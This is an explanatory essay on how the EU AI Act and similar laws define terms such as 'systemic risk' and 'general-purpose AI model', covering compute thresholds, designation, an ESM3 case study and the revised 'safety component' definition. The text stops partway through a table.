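# Legal and standards definitions of AI safety terms: what they bind and whether they change research usage

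## What is a stipulated definition, and why is it hard to get one used?

A legal definition sets what a word means within a particular law. Legislators have long defined words like "vehicle" and "employee", and in the 2020s they began defining AI safety terms. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024, defines "systemic risk" and "general-purpose AI model". California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the largest AI models, defines "frontier model" and "critical safety incident". These definitions can determine whether a company must run certain tests on a model or report an accident to a government office.

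Researchers already used several of these terms, mostly more loosely and not always in the same way from one group to the next. These terms therefore now have both a fixed legal meaning and one or more informal ones. It is unclear whether the legal meaning will displace the others. Several philosophers who study how people revise their concepts doubt that anyone can bring about such a change on purpose. Law seems to be an exception, since a legislature can back its wording with penalties, but whether it is one depends a good deal on what counts as "using" a definition.

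### Reporting a meaning and laying one down

A stipulative definition assigns a meaning to a term for a given text or setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains that this meaning need not match earlier use. A dictionary definition, by contrast, reports how people use a word, so an entry for "cool" is wrong if people don't use the word that way.

The philosophy paper *On Stipulation* gives an everyday example. An author announces that in this book "poverty" will mean having an income too low to meet one's basic needs. A reader who answers "that's false" has misunderstood, because the author made no claim about how people talk. Stipulations can't be untrue, but they can be useless or misleading. The reader can still object that the definition is a poor tool, perhaps because it misses people who have money but no clean water to spend it on.

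*Council Directive 2001/113/EC* (2001), which sets the European Union's rules for jams and marmalades, contains a statutory example of a stipulated definition. It counts carrots, sweet potatoes, cucumbers and the edible parts of rhubarb stalks as fruit "for the purposes of this Directive", and it defines jam as a gelled mixture of sugars, water and the pulp or purée of fruit. A producer may therefore sell carrot jam as jam if it contains enough carrot, and the label will list the grams of carrot as grams of fruit. The definition is not a claim about botany, and greengrocers may still sell carrots as vegetables.

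Few legal definitions stray that far. Official drafters treat every definition in a statute as stipulative, but they also want it to stay close to ordinary speech. In Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions*, part of the department's guide for people who write federal laws, the advice is to define a term only where its meaning departs from the common one, and then not to depart far. The guide's example of what to avoid comes from Canada's own Criminal Code, where "cattle" includes horses, pigs and goats. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* for drafters is stricter still: a definition may limit or extend the normal meaning of a term but must not contradict it. (How the carrots got past this rule is anyone's guess.)

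This advice often produces something closer to what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, a definition that respects some central uses of a word and stipulates the rest. The AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" is like this. The term still refers to a large risk, so someone who has never read the Act will roughly understand it. That makes the legal meaning easier to accept than a definition of "cattle" that includes pigs, but readers are also much more likely to miss that it departs from ordinary use.

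### How a definitions clause works

Most modern statutes gather their definitions in one place near the front. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the AI Act's definitions as legislators passed them in 2024, lists 68 entries under the opening line "For the purposes of this Regulation, the following definitions apply". The definitions therefore apply throughout the Regulation but not outside it, so "systemic risk" keeps its existing meaning in a newspaper, a lecture or a different law. Some jurisdictions give definitions a wider scope. In Canada, Department of Justice Canada notes, a definition in one act also governs other enactments on the same subject unless a contrary intention appears.

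Each entry then joins a term to its meaning with a verb, which determines whether the term keeps its ordinary meaning. "Means" limits the term to the definition given. The Commonwealth's *Definitions and Interpretation Provisions*, a chapter of a manual for legislative drafters, gives the example "'animal' means a farmed or domesticated mammal", which excludes even a domesticated hen. "Includes" adds to the ordinary meaning, so if "theatre" includes a cinema, a building where actors perform plays is still a theatre. The American lexicographer Bryan Garner gives the example of a law that says "Dog means cat", which would cover only cats, while one that says "Dog includes all cats" would cover both animals.

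In *Burgess v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a drug offence that state law classed as a misdemeanor could be a "felony drug offense" under a federal statute. Ordinary legal vocabulary suggests it could not, since felonies and misdemeanors are supposed to be different things. But the statute defined the whole phrase by whether the offence was punishable by more than a year in prison. The Court held that this definition alone controlled, because a definition that declares what a term "means" generally excludes any meaning it does not state. All 68 entries in the AI Act's list use "means", so a danger that falls outside the wording of "systemic risk" is not a systemic risk under the Act.

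A well-made definition does not order anybody to do anything. A writer in the State Bar of Michigan's journal objects even to the phrase "shall mean", because "shall" is a word of command and a definition commands nobody. The European drafting guide likewise forbids drafters to put free-standing rules inside definitions. The Commonwealth manual shows what can go wrong when they do, using the example of a planning law that defines "parking space" as an off-street space for a car, at least 3 metres by 6. The drafter presumably wanted to ban smaller spaces, but a developer who paints them can argue that they are not "parking spaces", so no rule about parking spaces applies to them.

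The AI Act sets out duties in articles separate from its definitions and uses the defined terms to identify who must follow them. Article 55 applies to "providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", where a provider is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Such a provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses; assess and reduce the systemic risks it may pose in the Union; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. These duties all depend on the definition, because a reader has to substitute its full wording wherever the short phrase occurs. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a web copy of the provision from a nonprofit that works on AI risk, shows this substitution by attaching the whole definition of "systemic risk" to the phrase four times.

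This gives a definition more influence than its place among the preliminaries tends to suggest. If legislators widen the definition of "systemic risk" by a few words, they widen every one of those duties without changing Article 55. The Canadian guide says that where a term is fundamental to a law, its definition amounts to a rule about whom and what the law covers, and drafters should consider presenting it as one.

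### Why laying down a meaning does not put it into use

Readers and writers both tend to forget a stipulated meaning, even within the text that defines it. *Minimize definitions*, a page of plain-language advice for American officials, warns that when a common word is given a special meaning, readers have often forgotten it a few pages later and assume the usual one. The page also quotes the philosopher Morris Cohen, who observed that anyone who defines a word against current custom will "sooner or later unwittingly fall back on the common use".

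Even a careful reader may fail to keep a new meaning in mind for the length of a document, and getting a whole community to adopt one is much harder. Philosophers study that task as part of conceptual engineering, the deliberate assessment and revision of concepts or of what words mean. *Local Conceptual Engineering in a Linguistic Subgroup and the Implementation Problem* (Matsui, 2024) divides the work into describing the concepts people have, assessing them, designing better ones and implementing the new designs. Researchers can do the first three themselves, but implementation depends on other people using the new meaning, and the difficulty of getting them to do so is called the implementation problem.

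Matsui breaks a successful implementation into stages. At first, everybody uses the word in its old sense. Then someone uses it, or proposes to use it, in a new sense, and others imitate them. The new sense becomes normal within a subgroup, like a dialect, and may eventually become normal for the whole community. A stipulation only proposes the new sense. The later stages depend on whether other people find it worth copying, remember it, and keep using it when nobody is checking. Matsui thinks that establishing a meaning only within a subgroup can still be a significant achievement, which is relevant to a field as small as AI safety.

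Legislators hold a formal office, which the poverty book's author does not. *On Stipulation* distinguishes speakers who hold such an office from speakers who don't. A teacher can settle which questions students must answer to pass the course, whatever the students think. Someone who suggests during a card game that a player who draws a diamond should lose a turn has no such office, so if the other players object that this would make the game too much a matter of luck, there is no new rule. A legislature is in the teacher's position, so its definition takes effect in law without anybody's agreement. That doesn't mean anybody will use the definition in their own thinking. Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, argue that institutions can do a great deal to enforce a concept's use, and cite the legal profession as a place where they already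 do. But that profession trains and admits its members, which makes it a special setting.

### Legal effect, compliance use and uptake

People who say that a legal definition has "worked" can mean any of three things, and it pays to keep them apart.

A definition has *legal effect* when it determines which duties apply to whom, regardless of what anyone thinks the word means. *Compliance use* occurs when a party uses the term in its legal sense in filings and internal procedures because it must. *Uptake*, which is what the philosophers want, occurs when people voluntarily use the term in the new sense in speech and thought outside the legal setting.

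Suppose a company called Larkfield sells a large general-purpose AI model to customers in Europe, and the model counts as one with systemic risk under the AI Act. The Act's definition has legal effect because Larkfield then owes the duties in Article 55, even if nobody at the company has read the article.

Larkfield's lawyers have read it. They set up a systemic risk register, write an assessment template, and send reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The engineers fill in their parts of the template, including those on chemical weapons and attacks on power grids. Every form uses "systemic risk" as the Act does, which makes this compliance use.

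At lunch, the same engineers use "systemic risk" to mean something else. Several hundred customers have built products on the one model, so a single bad update could break all those products at once. This sense is close to the one in finance, where systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, but it differs from the legal sense. The Act ties its definition to the model's most advanced capabilities, which have little to do with a botched update, so the engineers' favourite example probably falls outside the Act. Conversely, the possibility that the model might help someone make a chemical weapon takes up pages of the lawyers' register, but the engineers call it "misuse". The engineers don't dispute the Act's definition, but they don't think of it when they use the phrase.

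Larkfield therefore shows full legal effect, full compliance use and no uptake, but an outsider who read only its filings would not discover the lack of uptake. Even a thousand company reports that use "systemic risk" in the legal sense show only that the companies were required to file them. To detect uptake, one would have to look where the law doesn't require the definition, such as in engineers' design notes, their conference papers, and the examples they give when a new colleague asks what the phrase means.

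Legal effect and uptake can occur separately in other ways too. A firm that ignores the Act still falls under its definition without using it. A scholar in a country with no AI statute might find the definition in Article 3 useful and adopt it in her own work, even though it has no legal effect on her.

### Whom the definition binds

A legal definition has three audiences, and they stand in different relations to it.

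A definition in the EU AI Act binds the parties the Act regulates. Article 2 lists them in full, and the text is available in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, as *EU AI Act* (2024). They include companies that place general-purpose models on the Union market, wherever those companies are based, along with importers, distributors and organisations that use AI systems under their own authority. These parties have to arrange their conduct around the definition, even if they dislike it or don't use its terms themselves.

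The Act's definitions also bind officials and courts, but only when they apply the Act. They must then read each term as the Act defines it. They still have to decide what the words in the definition cover, which leaves them considerable discretion.

The Act does not bind researchers in their role as researchers. It does not apply to AI models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, nor to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The recital explaining these exclusions gives respect for the freedom of science as a reason. The amendments that took effect in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left both the exclusions and the definition of systemic risk unchanged. The exclusions concern what researchers do and build, and did not need to cover their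 vocabulary because the definitions applied only "for the purposes of this Regulation".

Spillover occurs when researchers adopt the legal or standards meaning of a term even though the rule does not bind them. This can happen because many of the people who write about AI safety work for the companies that must comply. Larkfield's engineers, for example, might fill in the lawyers' template and draft a paper on the same day, and the Act does not specify which sense of "systemic risk" they should use in the paper.

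## Which AI models carry "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act?

Larkfield, the invented company with the systemic risk register, has extra duties because its model belongs to the legal class "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". In most cases, membership in this class depends on the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, individual calculations with decimal numbers). This threshold comes after three linked definitions and a classification rule, which contain several undefined phrases. The definition of systemic risk itself does not mention the threshold.

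### Three definitions

The Act's definition of systemic risk builds on its definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63). In the European Commission's copy of the definitions, such a model must show "significant generality" and be competent at "a wide range of distinct tasks". Other developers must also be able to build it into a variety of systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider sells or releases the model, but excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. It includes models trained by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its training data, but doesn't require this method, so a model trained another way could also qualify.

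Most of this definition depends on "significant generality" and "a wide range of distinct tasks", but the Act defines neither phrase, nor, as the law firm Freshfields points out, "AI model". The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, give some help, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) draw on two of them. Under recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical case, because they can produce text, audio, images or video for many purposes.

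Article 3(64) then narrows the group to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This definition is relative, and the Act does not specify how many models count as "most advanced" or who must have recorded their capabilities. A literal reading might cover only the top model and any that tie with it. The Commission reads the phrase more loosely, to include models that are among the most advanced, and does not take it to refer to a fixed level. The threshold therefore rises as models improve, and a model could in principle fall below it while still being just as able to help somebody build a weapon.

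Harm comes in only with Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which roughly means to the companies that build on the model and to their customers.

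The words "specific to" exclude any danger, however large, that an ordinary model poses just as much as an advanced one. What counts as a systemic risk also changes as models advance. An early European Commission Q&A described systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. The ability to explain a dangerous piece of chemistry might therefore create a systemic risk one year but not a few years later, once every cheap model has it.

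### Two routes into the class

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, uses these definitions to classify a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Under point (a), the model must have high-impact capabilities according to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Under point (b), the Commission must decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

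Usually nobody tests a model to decide whether it meets point (a), because Article 51(2) presumes high-impact capabilities once the computation used in training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Legislators explained in Recital 111 that computation is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It is also practical, because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. The European Commission can change the threshold, but the 2026 amendments to the Act left it unchanged.

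Formally, training computation is only evidence of capability. Suppose a developer finds a much more efficient training method and matches the best models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the guidelines, its model joins the class as soon as it meets point (a), which it does by matching those models. But the European Commission's online FAQ says it does not expect providers below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or follow the safety duties unless it has designated their model. So for now, the Commission applies point (a) in practice almost entirely through the computation threshold.

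Officials who do notice can use point (b). Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a law firm's copy of the Act's Annex XIII, has seven criteria for them to take into account:

- how many parameters the model has;
- how large or how good its training data are;
- how much computation the training took, which officials may also infer from its cost, duration or energy use;
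- what goes into the model and what comes out, with "biological sequences" as an example;
- how it does on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
- whether its reach gives it a high impact on the internal market;
- how many registered end users it has.

Under the criterion on reach, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union is presumed to have a high market impact. That doesn't automatically put the model in the systemic-risk class, because reach is only one of seven criteria and the Annex gives them no weights and sets no pass mark. Point (b) refers to an impact equivalent to what point (a) sets out, but point (a) sets out only capabilities. The Commission therefore has a good deal of discretion over what "equivalent" means.

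### A number for "general-purpose"

Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so providers also need to know which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set out an "indicative criterion" because the Commission decided that listing the necessary capabilities was not feasible. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

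The threshold is roughly the amount of computation used to train a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data, which links it loosely to recital 98. Among the eight unnamed models that the Commission used for comparison, one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of training data comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters, fewer than the recital's one billion, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so it comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, above the threshold. The Commission had proposed a different value in its public consultation, but changed it after deciding that several small models from academic groups and research non-profits were unrepresentative.

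The Commission justifies the language condition by arguing that a model that generates language can "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and that no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities. It includes image and video generators on the weaker ground that their output is flexible enough to serve many tasks.

The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model that meets it but can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose, and a model that doesn't meet it can "exceptionally" be general-purpose. Most of the Commission's examples are narrow models. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both the computation and language conditions, but is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe. A chess model trained with the same amount of computation doesn't meet the language condition and is also narrow. The computation threshold therefore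 replaces "significant generality" in easy cases, but hard cases still depend on that undefined phrase. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the phrase means.

### Adding up the computation

For many large language models, a provider can estimate training computation with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from adding the roughly two operations per parameter that each token requires for the model's prediction to the roughly four required to correct the model. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

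Suppose Larkfield trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is sixty times the figure for a general-purpose model but below the threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same data would have exceeded that threshold from the start. Larkfield keeps the smaller model and, over the following year, trains it further on programming problems and on conversations generated by another model, which takes another 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

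| Case | Calculation | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| 200 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| First model with further training | 6 × 10^24 + 5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

The further training counts because the threshold applies to cumulative computation and because the Commission interprets "a model" broadly. In its view, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. If the same provider modifies it afterwards, the result is still the same model, even if it is sold under a new name. Recital 111 describes cumulative computation as what goes into a model "prior to deployment", but under the guidelines providers must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life.

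This reading also affects when providers must comply. They have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. The European Commission accepts that a model released now may still get this extra time if it comes from an old enough pre-training run.

Providers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts. The developer need not count computation behind synthetic data that anybody can download, or computation used for safety tests and failed experiments. It can also leave out the training of a "parent" model whose knowledge it distils into a smaller one. This last exclusion seems to favour developers who imitate existing models, since a distilled model can have much of its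 parent's ability while its developer reports only a fraction of the computation.

A provider may instead estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one example from the guidelines, an image model used 200,000 chip-hours. At 300 trillion operations a second and 50 per cent utilisation, that makes about 10^23 FLOP. Whichever method the provider uses, its estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 per cent, in its best judgement. A company that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, and Larkfield's 1.1 × 10^25 may be as low as 7.7 × 10^24.

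### When a modifier becomes the provider

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training.

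If a customer of Larkfield had done the further training in the example, the customer would be the provider of the new model, because the training used 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the customer's threshold would have been 2 × 10^24. The new model would probably also carry systemic risk, because a developer who starts from existing weights (the trained values of a model's parameters) must add the computation used to train them, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Larkfield's original model would remain below the systemic-risk threshold.

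Customers often don't know how much computation went into training the original model. If they can't find out or estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is already in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. For Larkfield's customer, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixtieth of what it would be if Larkfield had disclosed the figure, so a customer planning serious further training has good reason to ask for it.

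A modifier who becomes the new provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only the modification. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is presumed to be in it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently big enough to trigger any of these duties.

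### How a provider contests its classification

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that its model will meet it. The guidelines expect developers to estimate total training compute before a large pre-training run starts, so a company may have to report a model before training it. If the company doesn't, the Commission can designate the model anyway. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note, the Commission also gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

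A provider can argue in its notification that, "exceptionally", its model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The most natural argument is that the presumption is wrong for this model. Larkfield, for example, might have used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and got a mediocre model. It would then submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is still under way, with details such as the model's architecture, data and available tools. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence has to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission will also consider how far the computation exceeds the threshold, so Larkfield, at 10 per cent over, would have a better chance than a company at ten times the threshold.

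The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, and they continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Before rejecting those arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission designated the model under Annex XIII, the provider can instead ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons and no sooner than six months after the designation.

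### ESM3, a protein model that the definition may miss

The definitions fit chatbots fairly well but are harder to apply to ESM3, a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale, because it works with proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape or keywords for its function, and ESM3 fills in what is missing. Biologists can use it to design new proteins and compare thousands of variants on a computer. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research, while the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion run behind the company's own safety filters.

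Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Act's systemic-risk rules should cover ESM3. They compared its abilities with a seven-step model of a biological attack, from intention to release, and judged that it could make four steps easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. Under those rules, ESM3's provider would have to assess and reduce that danger, for instance by restricting access to the model. They also point to signs that legislators had such cases in mind. Recital 110 mentions biological risks and lower barriers to weapons development, and Annex XIII names biological sequences.

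Their evidence of danger is fairly weak. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective judgements based on the model's documentation, and they cite other researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much to real-world risk. But the systemic-risk class requires providers to check for danger, and one can want ESM3's provider to do that without being sure the model is dangerous.

However dangerous a model is, the Act can classify it as having systemic risk only if it is a general-purpose AI model. ESM3 may not meet this condition. It does many different things, but all of them concern proteins, and the Act doesn't say whether generality within one field is enough. Recital 98 favours including ESM3, since even the smallest version has more than a billion parameters. Recital 99 points the other way, since its examples of generated content are text, audio, images and video.

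The guidelines make it even harder to include ESM3, which produces protein sequences and structures. If "generate language" means human language, ESM3 fails the indicative criterion. Qureshi and colleagues think the Commission's reasons support that reading, because people communicate in human language, not amino acids. They also note that the guidelines exclude models built solely for physical systems and models that can only generate music, even if they can sing lyrics.

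Officials would probably apply the text this way, but the exclusion is less firm than the paper suggests. The Commission counts computer code as text, so its idea of language already covers more than what people speak. It has also kept an exception for models that fail the criterion but are general anyway. To apply that exception to a protein model, someone would have to argue that designing proteins, predicting their structure and annotating their function are distinct enough tasks to make the model general, which is not an unreasonable argument.

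Qureshi and colleagues also report 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP and 771 billion tokens for the smallest version, and conclude that it exceeds the 10^23 threshold by an order of magnitude. But 6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 771 billion tokens is only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The reported figure more likely belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, for which the same formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 for one pass through the data and about 1.07 × 10^24 for a little over two. Repeated passes count toward the total, and one of the Commission's examples has 164 of them. The smallest version would need about fifteen passes to reach even 10^23.

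If so, the version of ESM3 that anyone can download meets neither the compute criterion nor the language criterion. The paper proposes dropping the language condition from the guidelines, which the Commission could do without anyone else's consent. On these figures, that change would cover the largest ESM3 model, which already has filters, but not the open one, which is the paper's main concern. Another of the paper's suggestions, a test for generality within a specialised field, would work better without the 10^23 floor.

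No version of ESM3 was trained with close to 10^25 FLOP, so even as a general-purpose model it would enter the systemic-risk class only by designation. The paper describes designation under Article 51(1)(b), after a broad reading of "generality", as the easiest short-term fix, and recommends combining it with revised guidelines. A more thorough solution would be to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, general-purpose or not, but this would take a full legislative process. The paper also mentions export controls on dual-use goods, which do not currently list the weights of biological models.

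### A dangerous capability behind good safeguards

ESM3 may pose the kind of danger that legislators worried about without belonging to the class of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". One of the world's most advanced models could also belong to that class even if it refuses dangerous requests, filters catch what it lets through, the company vets its customers, and outside testers fail to get any help with a weapon.

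Point (a) of Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as carrying systemic risk based on its capabilities, without a test of harm. Under Recital 111, a model should likewise count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law's timetable, describes the Act more generally as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

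Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk that does not arise from a model's reach requires actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects. One could argue that effects are not reasonably foreseeable if the model's safeguards reliably prevent them. Article 52 gives this argument some support because it lets the provider of a model with high-impact capabilities show that the model presents no systemic risks, which would be impossible if the capabilities alone were enough to create the risk.

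Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider cannot get its model out of the systemic-risk class by citing safeguards it has taken or plans to take. The Commission states in its online answers that "mitigations do not change the fact that the model presents (acceptable) systemic risk". The provider must show that the model would present no systemic risk even without safeguards, so the label refers to risk before mitigation.

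This reading makes sense because the duty to keep safeguards in place comes from belonging to the class. If good safeguards took a model out of the class, its provider could then remove them without breaching that duty, at least until the Commission put the model back. Similarly, a chemical plant remains a hazardous site even when its valves are in excellent order, so inspectors keep checking them. The drawback is that the label is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is in use. A carefully guarded model and a poorly guarded one get the same label, so a newspaper reader might mistakenly think that the EU considers them equally risky.

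It also isn't always clear what counts as a safeguard. Suppose the company had removed all the virology papers from its training data, so that the model never learned the subject. That could count as a mitigation, which would not help the company, or as a characteristic of the model, which might. The guidelines ask providers who contest their classification how they curated their data, which suggests that curation can be relevant to capability, but they don't settle this case.

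A different mismatch concerns reach. Suppose Larkfield had a cheap, middling model with 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Its reach would be presumed to give it a high impact on the market, and the Commission could designate it as having an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, likewise states that a model may pose systemic risks because it is very capable or because it affects the internal market significantly "for other reasons". This fits how Larkfield's engineers use the phrase, since they mean something like a bad update that breaks thousands of products at once. But Article 3(65) still requires a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, which a middling model lacks. Larkfield would therefore have a legal duty to assess systemic risks even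 though, on a strict reading of the definition, its model poses none.

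## Who decides what an EU definition covers, and who can change it?

Suppose the European Commission designated Larkfield's middling model because of its reach, and Larkfield objected that the model poses no systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Commission officials would consider the objection first, but the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision. Legislators could also resolve the question for future cases by rewriting the definition.

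### Who has power over a definition

The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, pass most EU laws. Together they can rewrite any definition in the AI Act, but only on a proposal from the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this procedure is in general the only way to amend the Act. It can be fairly quick. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, in November 2025, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

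Legislators also let the Commission change some parts of the Act by itself, through delegated acts. The EU treaties allow this only for "non-essential elements" of a law. The 10^25 threshold counts as non-essential, which is a little surprising because it determines nearly every classification in practice. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can amend the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators, but it cannot change the definition of "systemic risk" or any other entry in Article 3. A delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months.

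Designation changes the status of one model without changing the definition. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt a designation, but the Commission decides whether to make it.

Most questions about coverage will probably never lead to a designation or a new law, because companies will follow the Commission's guidelines. These aren't binding, but officials will base their enforcement on them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company doesn't break any rule merely by adopting a different reading, but it risks an investigation, and the Court may then agree with the officials.

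The Court of Justice has the final say on what an EU definition covers, but it can't choose which questions it hears. A dispute reaches the EU's courts when a company challenges a Commission decision, or when a national judge asks what a provision of EU law means. The courts may therefore not rule on phrases such as "significant generality" for years.

### How the Court reads a definition

Most of the words in a definition are themselves undefined, so they need interpretation. The Court interprets a provision by considering its wording, context and purpose together.

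Courts start with the ordinary meaning of the words. EU laws exist in 24 equally valid language versions, so judges sometimes compare several. Courts also consider the context, which includes the other articles and the recitals. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that recitals don't bind on their own, but courts read the articles in their light. Finally, courts consider the purpose, meaning what legislators wanted the law to achieve. If the wording allows two readings, they usually reject the one that would defeat that purpose.

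The Court also normally gives a term in EU law an "autonomous" meaning, which is the same throughout the Union and doesn't depend on national law. Otherwise a company might owe duties in Portugal that it didn't owe in Estonia under the same article. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission uses "autonomous" differently in draft guidelines from 2026, to say that the AI Act's definition of "safety component" is independent of the definitions in other EU product laws. A part of a lift could therefore be a safety component under the rules for lifts but not under the AI Act, or the other way round.

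### "Safety component", a definition that legislators rewrote

The Act classifies some AI systems as "high-risk", and their providers must, among other things, manage risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, an AI system built into a product such as a lift or a toy is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. The duties apply to these systems from 2 August 2028.

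Under the old wording of Article 3(14), a component counted as a safety component if it fulfilled a "safety function", or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people's health and safety or property. The Act didn't explain what a safety function was. The law firm DLA Piper notes that companies were unsure when an AI feature stopped being a matter of performance or convenience and became a safety component.

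The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept all the old wording and added an explanation of the function test. A component now passes that test if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. The reason given in Recital 7 is that the old definition was not clear enough for providers to apply, and so might have put more systems in the high-risk class than the risks justified.

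The recital adds that the provider determines the intended purpose. It also excludes functions that serve only to assist users, optimise performance, make a service more efficient, automate tasks, add convenience or carry out quality checks unrelated to safety. This list appears only in the recital, so it guides judges without binding them.

The European Commission's copy of Article 3 defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider writes all of these, so it largely decides whether its system has a safety function. However, its advertising counts too, so a company that advertises its product as preventing injuries will struggle to convince officials that the product is only for convenience.

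The failure test doesn't depend on what the provider intends. The Commission gives the example of software that controls when lift doors close. The provider may only want an efficient lift, but a malfunction could injure someone, so the software is a safety component. The same applies to a lane assistant that the maker sells as a comfort feature and to a system that aims agricultural sprayers. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary from a society of technology lawyers, says that features that assist users or optimise performance fall outside the definition only if their failure creates no health or safety risk.

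The provider's stated purpose is therefore decisive only when a component's failure would endanger nobody. The table lists three of the Commission's examples and an invented case of this kind, a camera in a lift lobby that holds the doors for people still walking in. A separate sensor stops the doors from closing on anyone.

| AI component | Stated purpose | If it fails | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
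| Gas monitor that orders a shutdown | Prevent accidents | Gas may build up | Yes, under both tests |
| Lift door control | Run the lift efficiently | Doors may injure someone | Yes, under the failure test |
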